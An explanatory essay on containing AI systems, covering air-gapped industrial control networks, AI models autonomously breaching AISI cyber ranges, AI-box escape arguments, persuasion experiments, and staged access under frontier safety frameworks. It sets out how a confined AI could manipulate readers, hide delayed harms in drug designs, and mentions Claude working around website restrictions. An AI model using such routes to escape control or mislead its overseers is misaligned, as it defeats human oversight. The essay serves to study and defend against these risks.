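Engineers usually arrange the machinery and computers of an industrial site in layers. The bottom layer contains the pumps, valves, circuit breakers and sensors. Controllers, which are small, rugged computers, read the sensors and operate the machinery. The control room screens are in the layer above the controllers. The business network, which handles email and billing, is separate and connects to the internet. The control network and the business network should have a buffer zone between them, made up of a few computers that both can reach, so that no message passes directly from an office laptop to a pump.

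Power companies rarely go further than this, because a grid can't work as a set of isolated machines. Its operators must balance supply and demand second by second, using readings from power stations and substations hundreds of kilometres apart. Mandatory North American standards therefore require utilities to put an electronic perimeter around their important control systems and to send all traffic through guarded access points. Utilities may lease private lines for this traffic, but the control network is still large and has many entry points.

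Waterworks are simpler to run by hand and often worse protected. A city's pumping stations and tanks may be spread over a wide area, and a cheap mobile-phone modem at each one saves employees from having to drive there. In March 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency told states to include cybersecurity in their inspections of water systems. Several states and two water industry associations challenged the requirement in court, and the agency withdrew it that October.

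Nuclear power stations have the strictest separation. Guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission sorts a plant's computers into levels and lets data flow only outward from the most protected ones, which handle safety and security. Engineers in the office can read the reactor's temperature, but they can't send commands to its safety systems from there. Many older reactors also have analogue safety equipment that isn't connected to any network. Nuclear weapons command systems are harder to isolate than reactors because they have many outside data feeds.

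### Why real air gaps are rare

In 2011 Sean McGurk, who ran the US government's centre for coordinating cyber defence, told a congressional committee that in hundreds of assessments of private companies, his teams had never found a control network fully separate from the business network. They found an average of 11 direct connections between the two. These figures are old, but companies have since added a great deal of remote monitoring, so there is little reason to expect fewer connections now.

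The connections nearly always have a sensible purpose. A turbine's manufacturer wants to monitor its vibration from abroad and warn the owner before a bearing fails. Controllers need software updates, which have to come in over a cable or on a memory stick. Managers want production figures, and regulators and electricity market operators want data too. A contractor installs a modem for a two-week job and leaves it there, and people keep relying on a network diagram that doesn't show it.

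In January 2003, the Slammer computer worm reached the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio through a contractor's infected network. The plant's firewall would have blocked the worm, but the contractor's link bypassed the firewall. Slammer disabled a display of safety readings for almost five hours. Nobody was in danger, because the reactor was already shut down and staff had an analogue backup. The worm was spreading across the internet at the time, and its author had not aimed it at a nuclear plant.

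*Cyber Security at Civil Nuclear Facilities* (Baylon, Brunt and Livingstone, 2015), a study by the London think tank Chatham House, found that the nuclear industry was partly mistaken in believing its plants were air-gapped. Some plants had internet connections that their managers did not know about.

AI services now give companies a reason to open new network connections. A water company, for example, might buy an AI service that uses pump data to predict which pump will break next. The company can supply the data safely by sending copies of the readings outward, through a data diode if it can afford one. Giving the supplier's AI a login to the control network is more convenient, but it connects an AI to a critical system through a decision that seems minor at the time.

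### Stuxnet

The most famous attack across an air gap took place at Natanz, an Iranian plant that enriched uranium in thousands of fast-spinning centrifuges. Its control network had no internet connection. The worm used in the attack, which security researchers discovered in 2010 and named Stuxnet, had probably entered the plant on a memory stick or an engineer's laptop. The security company Symantec traced the early infections to five organisations with a presence in Iran. Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens continued to show normal readings. The Institute for Science and International Security, a research group in Washington, estimated that the worm may have destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has acknowledged it.

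The air gap made the Stuxnet attack harder, although people often cite the worm as proof that air gaps don't work. The attackers couldn't steer the worm once it was inside, so they had to learn in advance exactly which equipment the plant used and how to damage it. Few organisations could have done this in the 2000s, and the project apparently took years. An AI that is good at research could make this preparation easier, but it would still need someone to carry a file into the plant, and a plant can search people for memory sticks.

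The same weakness exists at the AI's end. If the laboratory's staff carry the model's programs out of the isolated building and run them on connected computers, the air gap depends on how well they inspect those programs. Staff can carefully inspect a few pages of code a day, but they would need other software to inspect a million lines.

### Controllers on the open internet

Many operators have no gap between their industrial controllers and the internet. Companies that scan the internet can count the controllers that respond to unsolicited messages. In its 2024 *State of the Internet Report*, the scanning company Censys counted more than 145,000 exposed industrial control services, about a third of them in the United States. The security ratings company Bitsight used a different method in *The Unforgivable Exposure of ICS/OT* (2025) and found that the number of exposed devices rose from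 about 160,000 to 180,000 during 2024.

These totals overstate the danger somewhat. *All that Glitters is not Gold* (Mladenov, Erdődi and Smaragdakis, 2025) estimated that 15% to 25% of the apparent controllers were decoys that security researchers had put online to attract attackers. Many of the real ones run something minor, such as the heating in an office building, but some run waterworks. In November 2023, hackers with links to Iran took over an internet-connected controller at a pumping station in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania. Attackers at the time were looking for controllers of this make that still had the factory password. The staff switched to manual operation and the water supply continued.

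That attack did not require AI, and a capable AI would not have made it much worse. The scans matter because isolating critical systems is supposed to be the safeguard that works against anyone's AI, and they found tens of thousands of operators who have not taken the first step.

### The AI Security Institute's hardest test

Most critical sites lack a full air gap and depend instead on firewalls, logins and separate zones, which a sufficiently skilled intruder might get through. AISI measures this skill with cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model tries to break into without human help. The 2026 results come from AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), an earlier AISI evaluation and *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*.

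| Range | What it simulates | Results |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10; GPT-5.5 solved it in 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | The newer Claude Mythos Preview solved it in 3 of 10 attempts; no earlier model had |
| Zero Energy | A hardened company network with no planted way in | GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished; GPT-5.6 Sol never did |

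Zero Energy is a range that represents a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate zones for office work, administration and research. It took five months to build. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the NCSC helped review its security design. The models started with a network connection but no login to the company's systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research zone. Earlier ranges contained a weakness for the models to find, but AISI planted none in Zero Energy, so the models had to do original security research. They formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools.

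*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

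Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. OpenAI's safeguards against cyber misuse were turned off, so an ordinary customer would probably get much less help from the same model. Those safeguards would offer little protection against a user who removes them from an open-weight or stolen model, or against a model that attacks on its own initiative inside the laboratory that built it.

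The network also had no people or AI to respond to alarms, only automated protection on its machines. How much defenders help depends heavily on who they are. In an exercise that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published in August 2026, its testers attacked a government services body and a water operator at the same time. One organisation's staff noticed the first malicious program and took affected machines off the network within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the testers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed them. The testers still eventually took over the main Windows network at both organisations, according to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026). An alert team would have had many chances to interrupt a 15-hour attack on Zero Energy, but a water company can't count on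 having such a team.

The models also had a better starting position than AISI had planned. A misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. The result is therefore weaker evidence that Astra can get through well-built outer defences. But specialists had spent five months on a small network designed solely to be secure, and they still left an opening they did not know about. Real operators run larger, older networks and give them less attention.

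The remaining limits could have raised or lowered the models' results. AISI had switched off one Windows security feature for technical reasons, and the software lacked the latest patches. The simulated company used no cloud services, which most real organisations do. But AISI notes that a larger budget, better supporting software or a human partner could all have improved the results.

The lesson for control networks is that software boundaries alone no longer reliably stop the best models when nobody is watching. Zero Energy contained no pumps or turbines and did not test a data diode, which has no return path for a program to find. The result strengthens the case for building the most important boundaries in hardware, as nuclear plants do.

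### Ordinary attacks and good practice

A week before AISI published its result, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers were combining ready-made hacking software with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that none of the weaknesses they exploited were new, and that the tools gave them no ability that a typical attacker lacked. AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) adds the agency's finding that good security practice would prevent nearly all of the attacks it had seen.

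Good practice means routine work, such as installing updates promptly, replacing factory passwords, requiring a second proof of identity at login and taking unneeded services off the internet. The title of the NCSC's post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, fits the controllers in the Censys count well.

The two findings are compatible because they concern different attackers. The NCSC was looking at criminals and others who use whatever models they can get cheaply and have plenty of easy targets. AISI removed the safeguards from the strongest available model and gave it a hard target. Good practice is enough against most attackers for now. How long it stays enough depends largely on how soon models like Astra become available without restrictions. If open-weight models match them within a year, a water company that has just mastered the basics may need to do more.

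The NCSC responded to the Zero Energy result with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, which describes the progress of frontier models as changing the risk calculation for all organisations. The agency has also warned of AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years. In *Cyber chief*, it blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

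Taking a controller off the public internet costs little, and there is no good reason to put it off. The argument for waiting is stronger for expensive isolation hardware. A water company that spends money on data diodes can't spend it on pipes, and serious AI attacks on infrastructure are so far mostly forecasts. In September, Martin noted that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates since a joint warning by Western intelligence agencies in June, while a comparable rise in attacks had not yet appeared. The NCSC reported a rise in attacks two months later, which weakens the argument for waiting considerably but does not justify expensive hardware everywhere.

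### Proving that software is secure

Operators who cannot cut a connection could try to make the software behind it much harder to attack. They could use formal verification, the method behind the machine-checked proofs in *Containment Verification*, to prove, for example, that a program never accesses memory it should not. Such a proof covers every input within its assumptions, not only the inputs that someone tests. The method used to be extremely slow. The proof for seL4, a small operating system core, took 20 person-years.

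Formal verification now takes much less work because of AI. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a project with Anthropic's partner Theorem in which Claude wrote machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. In some cases Claude first had to fix bugs it found. A skill that helps an attacker find weaknesses can therefore also help a defender remove them, and the defender's proof still holds against a more capable attacker.

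There is some practical evidence that verified separation works. *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Hartnett, 2016) describes an exercise in which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, gave professional hackers access to one part of the computer system of an unmanned helicopter whose software used seL4. The hackers could not get from there to the rest of the system. A gateway between a waterworks' offices and its pumps would need a similar guarantee, and its software is small enough for a proof to be realistic. However, the hackers were human, and nobody has published a comparable trial with a model like Astra.

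A proof covers only the properties stated in it. For example, one of Claude's proofs establishes only that certain test programs built from a library for a type of computer chip can't crash with a memory error, provided that they run one task at a time and the input stays below a set size. Controllers often stay in service for decades, so new, verified software would reach them slowly. Most of the failures in this history also weren't caused by faulty code. At Davis-Besse a line bypassed the firewall, at Aliquippa a controller was on the open internet, and Anthropic had a misunderstanding with a partner.

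Operators could also use AI to look for those openings. A model that can break into Zero Energy could search a water company's network for forgotten modems and old passwords, at a price even a small company could afford. Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. At a waterworks, for example, a defender's AI could cut off a town's water by shutting down the wrong pump, while an attacker loses little if his AI makes a mistake. The search would also give a capable AI access to the system the operator wants to isolate. It would be safer to let the model examine a copy of the network's settings on a separate machine and have an engineer make the changes.

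## The people who read what an isolated AI writes

An air gap leaves one channel open, because somebody has to read what the AI produces. Suppose a laboratory runs its new model on a computer with no robot arm, network or bank card, and three chemists read its answers each morning. On Monday the model recommends a new solvent, and by Tuesday afternoon one of the chemists has bought, mixed and heated it. The model has caused a physical event without controlling any machine. It didn't have to hire anyone, because the chemists wanted the result themselves.

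Researchers call an AI of this kind an oracle. Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined it in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012) as an AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would remain potentially dangerous. It could manipulate its readers, pretend to be benevolent, or try bribery and blackmail. It could also give answers whose effects eventually led to its release, without any reader knowingly deciding to free it.

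### Slow keepers and sealed worlds

The engineer Eric Drexler had argued that people could confine a superhuman AI, examine its results and use them safely. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) replied by asking readers to imagine being confined to their own house, with a limited data link to masters who think a million times more slowly. He argued that the prisoner could surely, over a few years of their own time, come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally free them.

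At that ratio, the prisoner has about 114 years to think during each hour of the masters' time. The prisoner needs only ordinary human ability, which is why Vinge called this form of superintelligence "weak superhumanity". But if the masters take one minute to reply, the prisoner waits almost two years. The prisoner can plan at length in that time and still learn very little about the people who have to act on the plan. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of thinking would give a dog's mind any human insight, so he didn't believe speed could replace every other ability.

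The philosopher David Chalmers considered a stricter form of containment in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). Developers would create the AI inside a simulated world and let nothing leak out until they had studied it. He concluded that a truly leakproof simulation was impossible, or at least pointless, because an AI that has no effect on its makers is no use to them. They must at least observe it, and observing it lets information out.

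Chalmers then made the much stronger claim that an AI far more intelligent than people would get out if it wanted to. It could work out which messages would get its makers to release it, for example by describing the diseases it could cure and the patients who would die while it remained confined. He therefore wanted developers to keep information about people away from the AI as well. Today's language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so their developers give up this safeguard during training.

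| Argument | Speed | Ability | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge: a fast mind will outwit slow keepers | About a million times human speed | Ordinary human ability is enough | The AI wants to get out |
| Chalmers: a sealed AI is useless | Any | Any | None |
| Chalmers: a superintelligent AI will talk its way out | Not essential | Far above human, especially in psychology | The AI wants to get out |

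It is very hard to dispute that a sealed AI is useless, but this shows only that some channel has to exist. The two escape arguments work only if the AI has a motive, which researchers can study separately from its ability. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reports experiments on public policy, finance and health in three countries. It separately measures how well a model's manipulation works and how prone the model is to manipulate, since a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other.

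Chalmers expected containment to fail against a superintelligence, but he thought simulated worlds would probably work for a while with early systems and would almost certainly be safer than giving those systems bodies. He outlined a form of staged containment in which makers who liked what they saw could allow limited communication and later connect the AI to the physical world.

### How much an answer can carry

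If some channel has to stay open, the laboratory can at least limit how much information it carries, which information theory measures in bits. One bit distinguishes two possibilities, and *n* bits distinguish 2ⁿ. Twenty yes-or-no answers can therefore pick out one of 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 messages.

A 1,000-word answer in English has roughly 6,000 characters, counting spaces. Each character carries only about one bit of information, because the text before it makes it fairly easy to guess. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character in 1951. The answer therefore carries roughly 6,000 bits.

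| Output | Bits | Number of possible messages |
|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer | 1 | 2 |
| A whole number from 1 to 100 | 6.6 | 100 |
| Twenty yes-or-no answers | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| A 50-word reply | About 300 | About 10⁹⁰ |
| A 1,000-word answer | About 6,000 | About 10¹⁸⁰⁶ |

Twenty yes-or-no answers a day add up to 7,300 bits in a year, more than the long answer carries. A model that remembers earlier sessions could in principle spread one message over many of them, so the staff would need to reset its memory between sessions.

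These counts don't measure whether anyone acts on the message. At five bits per letter, twenty yes-or-no answers could spell a four-letter word, but a chemist who has asked twenty questions about solvents won't look for a word in the replies. Yet one false "yes" could kill the chemist if the question was whether a mixture is safe to heat. A leader who asks an AI whether a missile warning is real also needs only a one-bit answer. A 1,000-word poem carries thousands of times more information than that but might affect nobody.

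The number of possible answers limits the model's influence when readers decide in advance what they will do with each one. Three yes-or-no questions have eight combinations of answers, so the staff could write a plan for each and reject any dangerous ones. The model could then only choose among plans that people had already accepted. Twenty questions have more than a million combinations, too many for anyone to inspect. A free-text answer can also propose something nobody had thought of, which is usually why people want one.

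### How persuasive AI is

In the most famous tests of whether a person would release an AI, a human played the AI. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, took that role in two private text chats of at least two hours, each with a volunteer who doubted that any AI could talk its way out. Both volunteers let him out. In *Shut up and do the impossible!* he describes three later games, of which he won one and lost two. Yudkowsky called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Five games are too few to estimate a success rate, and the players kept the transcripts secret, so nobody else can judge what persuaded the people who let him out.

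Controlled experiments now give much better evidence about persuasion in general. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. In three of their four experiments, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a person without being told which, and rated it again. The typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. The AI models moved opinions about 13 points more than a chat about something unrelated did, and every group of human persuaders moved them less than the AI models did.

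| Human persuaders | Points by which they moved opinion | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters after coaching with the AI that beat them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The fourth experiment measured behaviour by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with 7 pence for professional canvassers.

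Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered a new bonus after about four and a half months, the effect on donations had also disappeared.

The AI seems to be more persuasive because it can write more. Elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters and made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Participants were bad at noticing false claims, and an inaccurate persuader seemed hardly more dishonest to them than an accurate one.

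An earlier study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), covered 76,977 people, 19 models and 707 political issues. Training made models up to 51% more persuasive and prompting up to 27%, and the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

Other comparisons with people also favour AI. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) reports a quiz experiment in which participants followed AI persuaders 67.5% of the time and human persuaders with a financial incentive 59.9% of the time. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), chatbots arguing for immigration moved opinion by 0.203 scale points, against 0.135 for a short video of a human advocate. The advocate in the video couldn't answer objections, so this comparison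 is less fair to the human.

All these experiments put people in a conversation with a persuader. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a persuader that had to wait for a suitable moment. They built a chatbot for everyday use and randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income whenever the subject fitted the conversation. This moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, or about one percentage point in a hypothetical vote. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 percentage points.

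Part of the reason is that the subject never came up for 40% of the first group, even after the researchers added features to encourage it. If the whole effect came from the other 60%, the effect on them would be about 0.057 standard deviations, still far smaller than the effect of one open conversation.

### From changing an opinion to breaking a rule

Opinion shifts are weak evidence of what a trained operator would do. Someone who moves 13 points on a scale about tax policy risks nothing, while an operator who plugs a network cable into an isolated computer breaks an explicit rule, may lose a job and knows why the rule exists. No formula converts points on an opinion scale into the probability of such an act. The £1 donation is a closer comparison because participants gave up money, but most people already approve of giving to a children's charity.

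*Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (2025) cites an experiment by Leib and colleagues in which participants lied more for money after reading AI advice that encouraged dishonesty. A participant who tells a small lie in an experiment has less to lose than an operator, but the finding shows that AI advice can affect whether people follow a rule as well as what they believe.

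The persuasion results may understate the danger in two ways. First, most of the effect fades within months, which matters when a changed opinion has to last until election day but hardly helps here, because an operator has to give in only once. Second, Velez and colleagues found that persuasion was hindered by a shortage of openings, and that shortage is smaller in a laboratory whose staff read the model's answers closely all day and may discuss its access with it. A model that could argue for its release only within answers about solvents would probably be much less successful.

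Readers' trust in an AI may matter more than its eloquence. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered difficult reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with an AI assistant. When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they followed an always-correct assistant 67% of the time and an always-wrong one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the always-wrong assistant persuaded them 48% of the time and the always-correct one 38%. The participants couldn't tell from the conversation alone which assistant was reliable.

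In one part of these experiments, some assistants were accurate in four conversations and then argued for a false answer in the fifth, much as an AI might behave well until it matters. Participants still moved strongly towards the false answer. The comparison included only 24 people, who were students answering quiz questions, but the laboratory's chemists would be in a similar position after months of good advice from the model.

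Training helps somewhat. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), participants who had role-played the training of a language model had 42% lower odds of giving in to a persuasive AI. If half of untrained people would give in, this would reduce the share to about 37%. The result was barely statistically significant, and the test scenarios, such as a donation and a hotel booking, were much less serious than a breach of containment. Jones and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking resisted best, and that flattery was the tactic most associated with successful persuasion. A laboratory could consider both findings when choosing and training its readers.

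### Inventions that nobody can fully check

An AI might not need to persuade anyone to break a rule. *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, imagines an AI that can talk to only one person, Alice, who wants new technology from it. To build something no human could have invented, she has to carry out many steps she doesn't fully understand, and the AI can then act in the physical world through her. She follows every rule, so training her to resist manipulation would not help.

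This argument is strongest for inventions that people can test only by using them. Suppose the laboratory's model designs a drug, and none of the 3,000 patients in a trial suffers a certain serious harm. A statistical rule of thumb then puts the true rate below 3 divided by the number of patients, or one in 1,000, with 95% confidence. If ten million people then take the drug, as many as 10,000 could still suffer that harm. The trial also can't detect a harm that appears only after it ends, and an AI that wanted to hide a harm could design the drug to delay it until then.

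People can often check an answer they could never have found, so Yudkowsky and Soares go too far when they conclude that an AI is useless if it can't affect the world, and that letting it do so gives up the safety of isolation. The table lists outputs roughly from easiest to hardest to check.

| What the AI produces | How people can check it | What could stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| The factors of a large number | Multiply them | Almost nothing |
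| A mathematical proof | Run it through a proof-checking program | A mistake in what the theorem was supposed to state |
| Software | Review it, test it and prove specific properties | Any behaviour outside the tests and proofs |
| A new chemical process | Try it on a tiny quantity behind a screen | Dangers that appear only at full scale |
| A drug | Test it on animals and then in clinical trials | Rare or delayed effects |
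| A military or political strategy | Ask other experts and wait for the outcome | Most of what matters, until it is too late |

The laboratory could get much useful work from the first few rows. For example, nobody has to trust Claude to rely on its machine-checked proofs about open-source software. But people who hope AI will cure diseases or transform engineering mostly want things from the lower rows, where a check takes years or covers only part of the risk. Asking only questions with verifiable answers is a good rule for an early stage, though it postpones many of the benefits that made the AI worth building.

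### Must a controllable machine be a limited one?

The historian Michael Bess describes a broader dilemma in *Why We Should Defer the Creation of Autonomous, Human-Level Forms of AI*. If people constrain a machine rigidly, they keep control of it but limit its powers and usefulness. If the machine is truly intelligent and autonomous, it will find ways around its failsafe systems and reinterpret any moral code its makers give it. Bess therefore wants people to put off creating such machines indefinitely, until they are completely certain the machines would do no harm.

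Bess is right that controlling an AI usually makes it less useful. Vinge made a similar point about rules built into an AI's mind, and added that competition would favour the more dangerous models without such rules. Recent incidents give the dilemma some support. When Anthropic gave Claude access to live websites, the model was capable enough to do useful work there and also to work around the sites' restrictions.

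But Bess treats two kinds of constraint as one. The safeguards he criticises are mostly rules inside the machine, such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which a clever machine might reinterpret. Withholding a network connection is a physical limit, which a machine can't remove by reinterpreting it. A model can be brilliant at chemistry and still only be able to output text. Greater intelligence would help it persuade its readers or hide something in an invention, but it would still depend on people who can check its work, delay or refuse. Bess also assumes that an autonomous machine will want to escape its limits, which may be true but doesn't follow from intelligence alone.

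The dilemma is more convincing as a description of the long run. A laboratory that uses its model only for the tasks in the table whose answers it can verify has chosen the limited machine. It can make the machine more useful by improving its checks, but it gives up some control each time it accepts an answer it can't check.

### Safer ways to read

The experiments suggest several easy precautions. The AI lost its lead over the best debaters when its replies were short and came at a human pace, so a laboratory could limit the length and speed of persuasive material while letting proofs be as long as necessary. Staff could also regularly mix in questions with known answers to give readers prompt feedback on how often the model is wrong. However, a model that recognised these questions could answer them correctly and mislead readers on the rest.

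Developers could also try to remove the AI's motive to influence readers. In one proposed design, a random process hides some of the AI's answers from everyone, and training rewards only those hidden answers, based on their accuracy. The AI gains nothing from an answer that changes what people do, because nobody reads the rewarded answers. The design suits questions that events later settle, such as next week's temperature. It doesn't help with inventing a drug or a strategy, because people must read the answer before they can make the drug or try the strategy.

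Using several readers makes an occasional lapse less dangerous. Suppose each conversation has a one-in-1,000 chance of convincing a reader to break a rule. With ten conversations a day, the chance of at least one lapse within a year is about 97%. If two people both have to give in and their lapses are independent, the chance falls to about 0.4%. But an argument that convinces one reader may well convince another who reads the same text, so their lapses are not independent. The second reader should work from separate evidence, such as the chemists' own measurements, as American officers did in 1979 when they called the radar stations to check a false missile warning.

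The rules Yudkowsky wrote after his first two games gave the gatekeeper sole power to release the AI and forbade consulting friends. A laboratory can instead have chemists read the model's answers, and reserve the authority to change its access and the key to the network equipment room for managers who never talk to it. The managers would still hear the model's arguments second-hand through the chemists' reports, but only at the length and speed at which people write.

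## Granting access in stages as trust grows

The managers who hold the key to the network equipment room need a rule for when to use it. Without one, they would decide each request separately, under pressure from whoever wanted the access that week. Staged containment gives them a loop of four steps:

1. Fix the channels. The managers write down everything the model may use during the stage. For example, it may drive the slow arm inside a closed cabinet, with dyed water instead of solvents, while a chemist watches.
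2. Observe. Staff record what the model does, and also test it for abilities that its ordinary work would not reveal.
3. Compare. They check the results against thresholds that they chose before the stage began.
4. Decide. They widen the channels, hold them as they are or narrow them, and then start again.

Managers who choose a threshold after seeing the results will tend to choose one that the model has already met. Managers also need separate thresholds for widening and narrowing access. They might let the model handle a real solvent after ten thousand safe movements, but take away its robot arm after a single attempt to get around the program that checks its commands.

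Each stage should last longer than failures take to surface. Claude's false tip to the Philadelphia police took two months to come to light. Managers can also leave releasing the AI off the list of official options at the end of a stage. A commenter on *How to Study Unsafe AGI’s safely*, a 2014 forum post, suggests that this would make it much harder for anyone to release the AI.

### Thresholds for ability and thresholds for access

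The leading AI developers publish safety frameworks that contain parts of this loop. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compared these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The shared elements include a timetable for tests, an intention to bring out a model's full abilities during them, and conditions for halting development. Full ability is hard to measure, as the red marker in Anthropic's robot tests showed.

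OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tracks models' abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model with "High" ability needs adequate safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" ability needs them during development too. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still described the framework as the foundation of its approach.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, identifies levels of ability at which a model could cause severe harm unless the developer adds safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 since July, relies on public risk reports, some of them reviewed by outside experts.

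OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, also divides a model's life into stages. These are research in sandboxes, internal deployment with alignment tests and close monitoring, and external deployment with protection against misuse. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, adds that OpenAI trains its models without internet access. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. For research jobs, OpenAI can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction.

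| Developer | Threshold | Concerns | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | "High" ability in a tracked area | Ability | Safeguards before release |
| OpenAI | "Critical" ability in a tracked area | Ability | Safeguards during development as well |
| Google | A critical capability level | Ability | Additional safeguards |
| Anthropic | Ability to automate AI research, or to help develop new biological or chemical weapons | Ability | Analysis in the public risk reports |
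| OpenAI | A model in training reaches the internet | Access | The work stops automatically |

Nearly all of these thresholds concern ability, and a model that crosses one gets tighter safeguards. None of the three frameworks is organised around how much good behaviour a model should show before it gets a new channel. The laboratory could therefore take much of its rule for narrowing access from published practice, but it would have to write most of its rule for widening access itself.

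Developers can also move their own thresholds. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic's first policy in 2023 committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic replaced that commitment in a February 2026 rewrite and issued four more versions by July. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists thresholds for automated AI research and for biological and chemical weapons that have both changed since the previous report.

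Such changes can be justified, because the early thresholds were partly guesses about abilities that no model yet had, and bad ones should be corrected. But a developer that can change a threshold mid-stage could also do so because a model is about to cross it. Outside checks would help but are still weak. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an independent review, describes the new version of the framework as an improvement but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

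### Mythos Preview and Astra

In April 2026 Anthropic had a new model, Claude Mythos Preview, that was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company withheld it from the general public and gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so they could find and repair flaws in important software before other developers had similar models.

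Anthropic restricted who could use the model because of its capabilities, but a participating company could still connect it to its own code and computers. Before a wider release, Anthropic planned to test new safeguards on a less capable model, where a failure would do less harm. This is a good way to gather evidence for the next stage before granting wider access.

Later that month Bloomberg reported that a few people had gained access to the model without permission, through the systems of one of Anthropic's contractors. Every organisation that joins such a programme adds staff, suppliers and computers through which outsiders could get to the model.

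Tests can also raise concern about a model, as OpenAI's did in August. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes tests of Astra, then unreleased. OpenAI's framework rates a model's cybersecurity ability as Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated GPT-5.6 Sol as High. After a few days of testing Astra, the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical, and it published this conclusion the next day.

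OpenAI then isolated the test environments, restricted Astra's network and tool access, and paused internal activities that did not meet the stricter requirements. Monitors began to read the model's written reasoning in every agentic use, including training, and could call in security staff to interrupt risky work. The pauses show that staff had already been using Astra in ways that OpenAI no longer considered safe enough. A developer learns what a model can do only after building it, so the first stage has to be strict enough for a model with unmeasured abilities.

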